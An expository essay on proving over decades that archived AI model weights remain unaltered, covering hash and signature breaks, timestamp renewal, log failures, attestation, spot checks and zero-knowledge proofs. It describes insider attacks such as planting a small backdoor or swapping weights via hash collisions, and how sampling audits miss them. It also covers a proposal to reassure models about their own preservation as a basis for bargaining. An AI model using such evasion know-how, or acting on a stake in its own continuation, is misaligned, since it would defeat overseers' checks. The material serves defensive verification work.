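The shortage of independent witnesses is harder to fix, but for a log this small, a yearly newspaper notice can make up for much of it. If the keeper prints the log's size and root in each notice, an operator with two trees has to choose which root to print, and monitors following the other tree will find that their root doesn't match. An auditor in 2031 can look up the 2026 notice in a library and demand a consistency proof from that root. The notice protects earlier entries against a split view even if every cosigning witness is corrupt, provided that at least one monitor compares the printed root with its own copy. The witnesses then have to be trustworthy only between one notice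 and the next.

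## Keeping the proof valid for decades

Somebody in 2076 may need to rely on a newspaper notice or log entry from 2026 as proof. No hash function in common use has stayed secure for that long. MD5 was released in 1992, and researchers published a collision in 2004. SHA-1 followed in 1995, and they published a collision for it in 2017. SHA-256 has remained unbroken since 2001, but a fifty-year plan should allow for its replacement. Public logs often last only a year or two. An archive's evidence can remain valid if somebody acts before each hash function is broken and each log shuts down.

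### How a hash function fails

Suppose in 2045 someone finds a practical way to produce SHA-256 collisions. A reference digest that a keeper honestly anchored in 2026 would still be reliable, because a collision method can't produce a second file with the same digest as an existing one. The break would endanger digests anchored from 2045 on, and any earlier ones anchored by an insider who already knew the method.

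That insider would start with the true weights and a doctored version. A chosen-prefix collision attack, which researchers have demonstrated against MD5 and SHA-1, computes a short string of junk to add to each file. The junk brings the hash function to the same internal state for both files, so their digests match as long as the bytes after the junk are identical. In a model, the junk could sit in a table of numbers that the software never uses. After the swap, the doctored file still matches the hash recorded in every anchor.

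The spy program Flame, which researchers discovered in 2012, used an MD5 collision to pass as software signed by Microsoft. The cryptographer Marc Stevens found that its makers had an unpublished variant of the collision attack. An archive therefore has to allow for collisions becoming possible before anybody announces them.

A second-preimage break is far worse. An attacker in 2045 could take the digest from a 2026 newspaper and construct doctored weights that match it, and the notice would then fit both versions equally well. This kind of break is much rarer, though. Twenty years after the first MD5 collision, nobody had published a practical second-preimage attack even on MD5. Kelsey and Schneier showed in 2005 that for hash functions built like SHA-256, the attack takes less work as the file gets longer, but for a five-gigabyte weights file it is still infeasible, at roughly 2²³⁰ tries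 instead of 2²⁵⁶.

Haber and Stornetta pointed out in 1991 that a broken hash function does more harm to timestamps than to payments, because payments completed before the break remain valid while all earlier timestamps come into question. For an honest archive, a second-preimage break has this effect, but a collision break casts doubt only on digests from people who might already have known how to find collisions when they made them.

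### What a quantum computer would break

Most signatures in use in 2026 are secure because nobody can feasibly compute the secret key from the public key. A large enough quantum computer could compute it with Shor's algorithm, which would make these signatures "effectively meaningless," according to Google's TrustFabric team.

In 2045 an insider with access to a machine that can compute secret keys from public keys could recover the 2026 witnesses' secret keys. The insider could then forge the archival witnesses' statements, a log checkpoint and eleven cosignatures, all for the doctored weights and dated December 2026. Forgery would also weaken the evidence against dishonest logs. TrustFabric warns that somebody could sign a second tree with an honest log's key and make the log look guilty. An operator who really had kept two trees could also blame a forger.

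Quantum computers have no comparable shortcut against hash functions. Grover's algorithm reduces the search for a file with a given 256-bit digest from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, but these must run one after another, which would take about 10²² years at a billion steps a second. Using N machines speeds up the search only by a factor of √N. A quantum algorithm could in theory find a collision in about 2⁸⁵ steps, but it needs a quantum memory with about as many entries, so the 2¹²⁸-step collision search on ordinary computers is the more realistic threat.

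Anchors that rest only on hashes should therefore outlast those that rest on signatures. Linked timestamps constrain the date without any signatures, as Haber and Stornetta remarked, and a printed digest needs none either. Bitcoin uses both. Elliptic-curve signatures control who can spend the coins, and according to a news item quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the owners of four wallets untouched since Bitcoin's first year moved their money in December 2026, hours after a US government warning. But the dates of the blocks depend on hashes, so a thief who could forge those signatures still could not put a new digest into a block from 2026.

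### The findings and warnings of late 2026

That warning came two days after Anthropic published research on a different part of cryptography, and many people confused the two.

The research, published on November 30, concerned lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, which is the main US standard for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026) summarizes two outside assessments. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, judged that using the algorithm against the standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Cloudflare estimated that running it would take at least billions of error-corrected qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer,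 while existing machines have only thousands of qubits of any kind. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

ML-DSA is thus a reasonable choice in 2026, but an archive needs it to stay secure for decades, and the review group expects the attack to improve. ML-DSA uses structured lattices, and Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices," as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026).

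The warning followed on December 2, when ONCD, NSA, and CISA, the US government's main cybersecurity bodies, said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use. They added that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography." In a separate release, the NSA said that the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, present a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It advised owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately.

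Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the officials did not identify the companies or the algorithms. The NSA told operators to look for several unapproved methods, including the widely used EdDSA family of signatures and all elliptic curves except two large ones. But according to Matishak and Martin, it did not say that anyone had broken or weakened these methods, and it did not change its recommendation of the lattice standards. The examples it gave are all public-key methods, not hash functions.

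On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the government had been referring to mathematical weaknesses their researchers had separately found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name an algorithm either.

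The reference to the post-quantum standards is somewhat reassuring about hashes. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, consists almost entirely of calls to an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256, so if the findings don't affect it, they presumably don't help anyone find second preimages. The reference is less informative about collisions, because SLH-DSA doesn't depend on collision resistance in the same way.

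Outside experts disagree about what the companies found. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's list that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." Valsorda also thought the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum algorithm would be this urgent only after a big advance in quantum hardware, and nobody had mentioned one. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less confident, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the same larger curves and keys and would have led to a similar list without any new attack. A day later, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027, the browser would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, a common 256-bit curve, which fits Valsorda's reading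 but doesn't confirm it.

The question matters to archives because transparency logs and their cosigning witnesses mostly sign with Ed25519, a form of EdDSA on a 256-bit curve. If Valsorda is right, an insider may be able to forge a checkpoint without waiting for a quantum computer.

The episode also shows that an AI developer can learn of a cryptographic weakness before the public does. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods, which protects other people's systems. But an anchor has to constrain the developer that archives the weights, and some of that developer's staff may know a method is weak while outsiders still rely on it. An archive should therefore replace its cryptography well before anyone announces a break.

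### New signatures for logs and witnesses

According to TrustFabric, some logs already sign their checkpoints with ML-DSA, which the shared specification for log signatures now allows. Tessera, the team's software for running logs, also supports ML-DSA, and the team's staging witnesses return ML-DSA cosignatures. TrustFabric expects to phase out the older signatures eventually.

The new signatures are much larger: the smallest version of ML-DSA produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519. This is a serious problem for websites, which send signatures with every new connection, and browser makers are redesigning certificates to need fewer of them. The increase matters little for an archive, where the signatures on a checkpoint with the log's signature and eleven cosignatures grow from 768 bytes to about 29 kilobytes. Some formats will have to change, however. For example,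 a Sigsum entry is 128 bytes long, so an ML-DSA signature cannot fit inside it.

Hash-based signatures are a useful hedge against further progress on lattices. The simplest kind, which Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s, works like this for a 256-bit digest:

1. The witness generates 256 pairs of random secret strings, one pair for each bit of the digest.
2. The witness publishes the hash of every string. These 512 hashes are the public key.
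3. To sign, the witness reveals one string from each pair: the first if that bit of the digest is 0, the second if it is 1.
4. The verifier hashes the revealed strings and compares them with the public key.

To sign a different digest, a forger needs at least one string that the witness kept secret, and would have to recover it from its hash. The key can safely sign only once, because a second signature would reveal more strings, which a forger could combine with the first set. SLH-DSA, which NIST standardized in 2024, arranges a vast number of similar keys in trees, so a signer can sign repeatedly without tracking which keys have been used.

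| Signature | Signature size | Public key size | What would allow forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 32 bytes | a large quantum computer, or an ordinary attack on 256-bit curves |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes | a much better attack on structured lattices |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes | a serious break of its hash function |

SLH-DSA suits an archive because it requires almost no new security assumptions. If it uses the same hash function as the reference digest, a break bad enough to forge the signature would probably endanger the digest too. Signing is slow, which matters to a server that cosigns thousands of logs but not to a person who signs five statements a year. Archival witnesses could sign each statement with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and ask verifiers to require both signatures, so that a forger would have to break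 both schemes.

### Renewing evidence before it weakens

Replacing signatures protects new statements. Old ones need renewal, which means making new evidence with stronger cryptography before the old cryptography fails.

Bayer and colleagues explained in 1992 how to keep a signature useful as evidence after its signature scheme fails. Somebody timestamps the document and its signature together, at any time before forgery becomes possible. The timestamp later shows that the signature already existed when only the legitimate signer could have made it. In this respect, signatures are easier to protect than secrets. If a spy records an encrypted message today and breaks the encryption in 2040, nothing the sender does in between will help.

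A keeper with signed statements from 2026 can protect them all with little effort and without opening the vault. The keeper collects the witnesses' statements, the timestamp tokens and the cosigned checkpoints, hashes them together, and records the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain and a newspaper. The files total only a few hundred kilobytes. An ordinary timestamping service would be a poor choice because it may itself use the threatened kind of signature.

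Timestamps need renewal too. The correct rule is to use the new method to timestamp the old certificate together with the document. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta gave this rule to correct a mistake in the 1991 paper, which advised timestamping only the old certificate.

Let H be the old hash function, G the new one, W the weights and C the 2026 certificate, which contains H(W). Under the 1991 method, the keeper timestamps G(C) in 2040. Suppose that in 2045 an attacker learns to find second preimages for H and constructs doctored weights W′ with H(W′) = H(W). C also matches W′, and the renewal confirms only that C is old, so W′ passes every check. Under the corrected rule, the keeper timestamps G(W ‖ C) in 2040. The attacker would then also need G(W′ ‖ C) to equal G(W ‖ C), which isn't feasible while G is unbroken.

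To renew the proof for a manifest, the archivist has to hash every file again with the new hash function, G, and write a new manifest. Hashing only the old manifest with G is not enough, because its lines contain digests made with the old function, H. Someone who can find a second preimage under H for a weights file can replace that file without changing the manifest, and the manifest's new digest will still match. If the keeper published a salted commitment, the renewal must also cover the salt.

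### Reading the archive again

Hashing a terabyte takes only minutes or hours, but somebody has to open the vault, decrypt the weights and run a program over them, perhaps for the first time in 20 years. An insider could use this access to have the program compute H from the true files and G from doctored ones. The keeper could then publish a notice that the two digests belong to the same model, and the doctored files would have a genuine new digest, anchored on the correct date.

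Anyone who later checks both digests will catch this, because the doctored files do not match the old digest. However, people tend to stop checking a hash function's digests once it has a bad reputation, and maintainers remove it from software libraries. Even a broken hash function always gives the same bytes the same digest, so a mismatch still proves that the bytes are different, though the keeper might argue that it means nothing. A match under the old function may prove little by 2060, because a broken function can give different files the same digest. Verifiers should go on checking the old digest indefinitely, and the archive's description of its hashing procedure should specify the old function in full.

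Witnesses should watch the renewal, as they did the original archiving. Their program should read each block of data once and pass it to both hash functions, so that the two digests come from the same bytes. The keeper should renew the proof while H still resists second preimages, since otherwise an insider could prepare files that also match the old digest. If the keeper also anchored a digest of the encrypted files, a storage company can renew that digest without the key.

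A keeper can avoid most of the difficulty by using two hash functions from the start. SHA3-256 has a quite different internal design from SHA-256, so a discovery that breaks one probably won't break the other. A second column of digests adds about 14 kilobytes to the manifest, and the keeper can compute both digests in one reading of the weights. If SHA-256 fails in 2045, the SHA3-256 digest from 2026 will still identify the original weights, and nobody will have to trust a second ceremony.

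Both functions should be public standards. Haber and Stornetta observed that a signer has every reason to choose a good hash function, while someone who wants a false timestamp may prefer one whose collisions are easy to find. So if a keeper proposes its own faster function in 2045, others should be suspicious.

### The Evidence Record Syntax

Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch turned the renewal rule into an internet standard, the Evidence Record Syntax (RFC 4998), in 2007. An evidence record is a file that accompanies an archived object and contains all its timestamps in order. One timestamp can cover many objects through a Merkle tree.

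The standard has two forms of renewal. If the signature on the latest timestamp is weakening but the hash function is sound, the archivist hashes that timestamp and obtains a new one for the result. If the hash function is weakening, the archivist hashes the object again with a new function, hashes all the earlier timestamps with it too, combines the two results and has them timestamped. In simplified form, the record for an archived model might develop like this:

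```
2026   T₁ = timestamp of H(W)
2027   T₂ = timestamp of H(T₁)                    stronger signature
2040   T₃ = timestamp of G( G(W) ‖ G(T₁, T₂) )    stronger hash function
```

A verifier in 2060 checks the timestamps from newest to oldest. T₃ must be secure by the standards of 2060. T₂ only has to have been secure in 2040, when T₃ covered it, and T₁ in 2027, when T₂ covered it. Because each timestamp protects the one before it, only the newest has to be secure at the time of verification.

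This reasoning requires the verifier to know roughly when each method failed. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will not publish exact discovery timelines for the 2026 findings. A renewal made years before the first public warning is hard to dispute, but one made a month after it might have come too late.

Renewal also can't improve the original evidence. If a dishonest service put a false date in T₁, then T₂ and T₃ will preserve it. The standard was written with ordinary signed timestamps in mind, so an archive should anchor at least the first timestamp, and preferably each renewal, somewhere that doesn't depend on one service's honesty.

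### How logs fail

A log can fail overnight, whereas cryptography usually takes years to weaken. The best record of log failures comes from Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website certificates. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* (2025), Ayer counted 23 failures since 2016, 16 of them fatal to the log.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log promised to add a certificate but never did | 6 | 6 |
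| The log added certificates too late | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for days | 5 | 3 |
| The log signed conflicting checkpoints | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Somebody compromised the log's secret key | 1 | 1 |

Ayer attributes only one of the 23 failures to a security compromise. Six happened because logs accepted certificates faster than they could add them to the tree, and four more probably had the same cause. Another six happened because logs used databases that were unsuited to the task and hard to repair. Ayer estimates that simpler designs would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures, and recommends that a log give no receipt until it has stored a new signed root. An archive can get the same protection itself by insisting on an inclusion proof.

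Conflicting checkpoints, the evidence that would prove a split view, can also result from an accident. In 2016, an operator signed conflicting checkpoints by reusing a log's key for a test log. An auditor who finds two such checkpoints can be sure that the log is unreliable, but needs other evidence to show that anyone meant to deceive.

The log Yeti 2022, which had more than 65 million entries, failed because of a single changed bit. Ayer's monitoring service raised an alarm about it on June 30, 2021. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the failure to entry 65,562,066, where the hash of the certificate was not in the tree. Ayer flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn and found that one of the resulting values was in the tree. A hardware fault, or possibly a cosmic ray, had changed that bit before the operator signed the root.

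The operator of Yeti 2022 could not repair the damage, and the log stopped accepting entries. Changing the entry to fit the damaged hash would have required finding a preimage, and signing a corrected root for the same number of entries would have created two conflicting checkpoints. Andrew Ayer explained on the logs' mailing list at the time that an earlier log, Nimbus 2018, had been recoverable because its operator could still supply entries that matched the signed tree.

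An archive would have been left without a valid proof only if it owned entry 65,562,066. All the other entries were still in the tree, and anyone who had saved an inclusion proof and a checkpoint for one of them could keep using both. A keeper that verifies its inclusion proof on the day it registers a model would discover such a fault in time to register again.

### Planned closures

Most certificate logs that close do so on schedule, not because they failed. Operators divide the logs by certificate expiry date, typically into half-years, and shut each one down once all its certificates have expired. Valsorda stopped new entries to the log Tuscolo2025h2 on January 13, 2026, and took it offline six days later.

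Preserving the log was harder than expected. It exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes per item, so Valsorda offered it as a torrent, which works only as long as somebody keeps sharing the file, and asked whether anyone knew of a long-term home for large logs. After Ayer objected that Chrome still listed the log as usable and that its absence would set off false alarms, Valsorda put it back online for reading. Another operator proposed to delete or reuse the storage for each of its logs 45 days after the last entry. One person who monitored the logs was still working through those from 2025 and was thinking of giving up for lack of resources.

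This is acceptable for websites. Ayer explains that Chrome and Apple require a certificate to have receipts from several logs, but only one of those logs has to be in good standing when the browser checks. The others count if they were in good standing when they issued their receipts. If all the logs fail, the website's owner requests a new certificate, which works as well as the old one. Certificates expire within months or a few years, so nobody will need a record of today's certificates to visit a website in 2076.

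If the 2026 log disappears and the keeper registers the model again in 2031, the new entry proves only that the digest existed in 2031. An insider who altered the weights in 2029 could get the same kind of entry for the altered version. Because a weight archive cannot replace the 2026 evidence, it has to preserve that evidence independently of the organizations that produced it.

### A proof that works offline

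The keeper should collect everything a verifier needs in one self-contained bundle as soon as the model is in the archive. For each model, the bundle would contain:

- the log entry and the full statement behind it, with the inclusion proof;
- the checkpoint with its cosignatures, and the list of logs, witnesses and public keys that verifiers trusted at the time;
- the archival witnesses' signed statements and the annotated script of the ceremony;
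- the finished Bitcoin proof and the relevant block headers;
- a scan of the newspaper notice, with the date, edition and page number, so that a reader can find the original in a library;
- the renewal timestamps, which the keeper adds as it makes them;
- a plain description of the hashing procedure and every file format, with a small worked example on which a programmer can test new software.

Most of these items are a few kilobytes each. A year of block headers, enough to show how much computation has been added since the timestamp, takes up about 4 megabytes. If the manifest and any salt must stay confidential, the keeper can give sealed copies to a few of the witnesses and leave both out of the other bundles.

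The keeper, the archival witnesses, a national library and anyone else willing to take the bundle should each hold a copy. Once a year, somebody outside the company should verify one copy on a computer with no internet connection. If any step fails because it needs a website or server, the bundle is incomplete, but the missing piece is probably still available.

These items cannot rule out a second digest for the same model. To do that, a verifier needs the entire log, which independent mirrors can provide because they keep complete, current copies. A small log made for model archives also fits in every bundle, whereas the certificate log Tuscolo2025h2 was too big for the Internet Archive after a single season.

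When the log has to close, its operator should sign a final checkpoint and have the witnesses cosign it. The mirrors then confirm that their copies produce the same root, and the keeper prints the root in its next newspaper notice. The successor log's first entry should also contain that root. Without these steps, an insider could later forge extra entries at the end of the old log, and few people would remember where it had ended.

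Several anchors protect the archive best if they fail for different reasons:

| Event | Witnesses' statements | Log entry | Newspaper notice | Bitcoin proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery of 2026 signatures becomes possible | doubtful unless already renewed | doubtful unless already renewed | unaffected | unaffected |
| The log shuts down | unaffected | survives in bundles and mirrors | unaffected | unaffected |
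| Every copy of the bundle is lost | survive only in witnesses' own files | survives only in mirrors | survives in libraries | of no practical use |
| Second preimages for SHA-256 become possible | fail | fails | fails | fails |

The last row is the same for every anchor because they all contain the same digest, so publishing it in more newspapers would not help. The keeper can protect against the event in that row only by giving each anchor a second digest, made with a different hash function, while the weights are still known to be original.

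## What a later comparison proves and who can make it

Suppose a researcher in 2031 finds a model's reference digest in a 2026 newspaper and wants to know whether the archive still holds the same weights. The weights are secret, so the researcher has to rely on the keeper to compute the current digest. But if an insider has altered or deleted the weights, the keeper can still report a match by copying the 64 characters printed in the newspaper.

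A signature on the report doesn't help. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects to signed receipts from AI services because the signer is the party the customer wants to catch cheating. Researchers at FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) discussed the wider problem of how to check AI systems without unrestricted access to their weights. Their topics included confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation, all of which an archive could use.

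### Hashing under supervision

The archival witnesses, or their successors, can return to the vault, hash the decrypted weights on their own computer as the witnesses did during archiving, and compare the hash with a digest they looked up beforehand. An outsider who relies on this comparison has to trust the visitors and their computer, but not the keeper.

The keeper, in turn, worries that the visitors' computer could carry secret weights out of the building. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design for parties that distrust each other. It separates the large machines that rerun AI computations from minimal trusted machines that hash, compare and control which information gets out. An archive needs only a minimal machine. If that machine outputs only "match" or "no match", it can leak almost nothing, and it is simple enough for both sides to inspect.

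The hashing takes a few hours at most, so travel and staff time make up most of the cost. A yearly visit is affordable, but a monthly one would be a burden.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A remote check would go like this:

1. The outsider sends the keeper a fresh random number.
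2. The processor loads a published hashing program into the sealed area and computes the program's own hash.
3. The program decrypts and hashes the weights.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the program's hash, the random number and the digest of the weights. The signing key belongs to the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for it.
5. The outsider verifies the signature, confirms that the program is the published one, and compares the digest with the anchored one.

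The random number stops the keeper from reusing an old statement. The hashing takes about as long as usual and nobody has to travel, so the keeper could publish a result every week.

Song points out that attestation shifts trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and to the chip's ability to keep secrets from leaking through side channels such as timing or power use. Song also objects that attestation ties AI services to particular graphics processors, but this matters less to an archive because an ordinary server processor can do the hashing. A bigger problem is that the keeper owns the machine and can spend years alone with it. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted the attestation key from an Intel server processor using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An insider with such a key can sign an attestation for any digest.

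The sealed program also needs the key that decrypts the weights. Anthropic says that in its design for running models in such environments, a keyserver ultimately determines which ones are trusted. The company is exploring versions in which other parties validate the code and manage independent keyservers. As long as no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere, this arrangement would also prevent an archive's staff from secretly retraining the weights, because they couldn't decrypt them without an outsider's approval.

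### Random spot checks

Cloud storage has a similar access problem. A storage company might delete files that customers rarely read and sell the space again, or hide an accidental loss to protect its reputation. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, describes how a customer can check for missing data without downloading the file. The customer picks random pieces of the file, and the company has to prove that it still has them.

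The simplest version for an archive uses a Merkle tree. The keeper encrypts the terabyte, divides it into 244 million blocks of 4,096 bytes, builds a tree over them and anchors the root. An auditor later requests 460 random blocks, and the keeper returns them with their paths to the root. The response is about 2.3 megabytes, and anyone can check it. Because the blocks are encrypted, they reveal nothing useful about the model.

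Ateniese and colleagues compress the answer with tags. Let bᵢ be block i, read as one very large number. The tags use a secret exponent d and a public exponent e that undoes it, as in an RSA signature. In the publicly checkable version, with the sampled blocks renumbered 1 to c, all arithmetic on tags is modulo a large number N:

```
tag       Tᵢ = ( h(i) · g^bᵢ )^d
answer    M  = a₁·b₁ + a₂·b₂ + ... + a_c·b_c
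          T  = T₁^a₁ · T₂^a₂ · ... · T_c^a_c
check     T^e = h(1)^a₁ · ... · h(c)^a_c · g^M
```

Here h is a hash function, g is a fixed public number, and the auditor chooses the multipliers a₁ to a_c at random. The keeper needs the sampled blocks to compute M, and nobody without d can make a valid tag for an altered block. The answer is slightly larger than one block, however many blocks the auditor samples. In another version, the challenge and the answer are each just over a kilobit, but only the holder of a secret key can check the answer.

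In cloud storage, the customer makes the tags and uses them to check the storage company. An archive's keeper fills both roles, so an insider who has d can tag altered blocks. The archival witnesses should therefore generate the key and compute the tags themselves. With a 2,048-bit N, the tags for a terabyte take about 62 gigabytes. The scheme's security depends on RSA, which a large quantum computer would break, whereas the Merkle version depends only on a hash function.

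The value M also leaks information about the blocks. An auditor who asks about the same 460 blocks 460 times, with different multipliers, gets enough equations to solve for all the blocks. The keeper can avoid this by encrypting the blocks before tagging them.

Spot checks are fast. In experiments by Ateniese and colleagues, checking a 64-megabyte file took about 0.4 seconds with sampling and 1.8 seconds without, and disk speed was the limiting factor. A check of 460 blocks reads less than two megabytes, so it takes little longer for a terabyte.

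### What sampling misses

If a fraction f of the blocks has changed, one random check misses the change with probability 1 − f. The probability that at least one of c checks finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᶜ

With f = 1% and c = 460, P is about 99%. The size of the file doesn't appear in the formula, which is why 460 checks work as well for a terabyte as for the 10,000-block file that Ateniese and colleagues use as their example. (Choosing 460 different blocks does slightly better than the formula, which allows repeats.) The result depends heavily on f:

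| Share of blocks changed | Chance that 460 checks find it | Checks needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | practically certain | 7 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 4,603 |
| one in a million | 0.05% | 4.6 million |

Ordinary retraining changes weights throughout the model, so a few checks are enough to detect it. But an insider who adds a small backdoor or edits the tokenizer may change only a handful of blocks. If one block in the terabyte has changed, an audit of 460 checks finds it about once in 530,000 audits, so daily audits for 50 years would have about a 3% chance of finding it.

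An auditor is more likely to catch a change by requesting every small file, such as the configuration and the tokenizer, in full each time. Spot checks can still miss small edits to the weights. *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) acknowledges that spot checks cannot detect the corruption of a single byte, and notes that changing one bit can be enough to destroy an encrypted file. Somebody has to hash all the data to detect a small deliberate edit reliably.

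Witnesses can prepare later checks during the archiving, so they don't have to return to the vault. They choose 50 secret random numbers r₁ to r₅₀, compute H(rᵢ ‖ W) for each, and take home the numbers and the hashes. Every year they reveal one number, and the keeper has to return the matching hash, which requires reading all of W. The random number must come first in the input, because if it came last, the keeper could process W once, save the hash function's internal state, delete the weights, and still pass every check. At the hashing speeds that Spoczynski and Melara report, preparing 50 hashes for a terabyte of weights takes 5 to 10 hours. The method fails if a witness leaks the unused hashes, and it ends when they run out.

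Error-correcting codes make small changes repairable. A Reed-Solomon code can turn every four blocks into six, any four of which are enough to rebuild the originals. The tags or block digests show which blocks are damaged. To destroy the original, an insider has to damage at least three blocks in one group. This is easy if the insider can tell which blocks belong together, so Ateniese and colleagues hide the groups by shuffling and encrypting the extra blocks. The insider then has to damage so many blocks that spot checks will detect it. With reasonable settings, the chance of a successful attack fell from about 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰.

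This protects an archive only if somebody other than the insider holds the keys that hide the groups. Curtmola and colleagues likewise point out that a code a storage company applies itself protects against accidents but not against its own malicious staff. An undetected edit stays in the working file until somebody repairs it, so anyone who brings the model back into service should still run a full hash first.

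A code combined with spot checks gives a *proof of retrievability*. *A coding theory foundation for the analysis of general unconditionally secure proof-of-retrievability* (2012) credits the idea to Juels and Kaliski. Besides the questions and answers, the definition includes an extractor, a procedure that can rebuild the whole file from any keeper that answers a large enough share of the questions correctly. A scheme must store enough extra data or read enough of what it stores during audits. *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (2020) analyzes an attacker who corrupts a few randomly chosen bits. If a scheme stores too little extra data and its audits read too little, this attacker has at least a 3/8 chance of passing the required audits even though nobody can recover the original.

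### The proposal for a proof of retention

A 2026 proposal for a "proof of retention" would make such checks routine and public. A developer would register a fingerprint of the weights when it archives them, then post a short proof at regular intervals that its file still matches. Anyone could check the proof, which should reveal nothing except that the developer still has the file. According to the proposal, this is safer than escrow, in which somebody else holds the weights, because it creates no new copies.

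The argument draws an analogy with anesthesia, which patients accept because a century of law, professional standards and experience supports their trust in doctors. Retired models have no comparable basis for trust. A developer could delete one without anybody knowing, and outsiders can't check a promise such as Anthropic's to preserve its weights. A long public series of proofs would gradually build that trust. Developers could start voluntarily, standards bodies such as NIST could write down the procedure, and a regulator could later require it.

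The proposal estimates that storing a model of several terabytes would cost a few hundred dollars a year on ordinary cloud services, or about $10,000 over 30 years with redundancy. It describes this as well under 0.1% of the cost of training, which is true for any model that cost much more than $10 million to train. Because a developer could register a file of zeros, the proposal relies on outside auditors to link the fingerprint to a real model. The auditors could use the access they already need for safety evaluations, or saved prompts and responses if the developer's records were inadequate. A developer could post its first proof on the day it deploys the model and leave the linking until later.

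The proofs are meant to convince AI systems as well as people. The proposal treats credibility as the basis for trust, and trust as the basis for bargaining between developers and models. According to the proposal, models perceive only text, so they often become suspicious when they consider how they could know anything, and cryptographic evidence seems to reassure them.

This support is anecdotal. A model is also in a worse position than a person to check the evidence, because whoever controls its input can show it a fake newspaper notice, a fake proof and a message that the proof is valid. Even if the model runs the verification program itself, it receives the output through software that the developer may control. The record is therefore most useful to a model that can get it through several channels independent of the developer.

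For people, the proposal works well against deletion, the main threat it addresses. Spot checks on encrypted blocks meet its requirements and can be done with existing tools, and a missed deadline is a warning. Detecting small alterations is much harder, because the public proof would have to cover every byte without disclosing any.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

In principle, the keeper can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it knows a file with the anchored digest and reveals nothing else about the file. The keeper writes the hash computation as a huge system of equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and answers random challenges that a false computation would almost certainly fail. The outsider has to trust the cryptography and the verification software, but doesn't have to trust a visitor or a chipmaker.

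The equations require the most computation. According to *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving what a language model computed, SHA-256 takes about 25,000 equations for each 64-byte block, so *NanoZK* keeps it out of its proofs. A terabyte has 15.6 billion such blocks and would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ equations. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) keeps a model's weights hidden and publishes their digest under Poseidon, a hash function designed to take little computation inside proofs. But Poseidon dates only from 2019, and for an archive that has to last for decades, there is reason to prefer a function that cryptographers have studied for longer.

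Proving an ordinary hash function now looks feasible. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that proving BLAKE3 takes 1.3 to 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block on one graphics processor. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 6 to 13 hours. The proof would cost roughly $15 to $32, based on Solberg's prices of about $2.50 an hour.

The true cost would be higher. Solberg measured at most 16 megabytes at a time, so a terabyte would need about 63,000 separate proofs and a way to combine them, which Solberg has not finished building. The system is also not yet zero-knowledge. Its proofs about a model's replies reveal parts of the committed weights, and about 19,000 such proofs would reveal all of them. But an archive can prepare for a finished version by anchoring a BLAKE3 digest next to the SHA-256 one while the witnesses can still confirm that the weights are original.

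Developers have worked more on proving what a model outputs than on proving that a file still exists. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a reply came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg reports that FlashProve works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, hides the weights, and produces proofs of about 18.8 megabytes.

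If witnesses tied such a commitment to the reference digest during the archiving, the keeper could later prove that the preserved model still runs and gives a particular answer, which a digest cannot show. But FlashProve first converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, so the proof applies to a closely related model rather than the original. Each token also uses only 16.15 billion of the parameters, so a proof about a short text provides little evidence about the rest. Song's own system keeps the original arithmetic and reduces the work of verification by checking random parts of the computation. At its default settings, a provider can skip nearly half of the computation without failing the check. That may be acceptable to a customer who suspects a cheaper substitute, but not to an archive that needs to detect a small edit.

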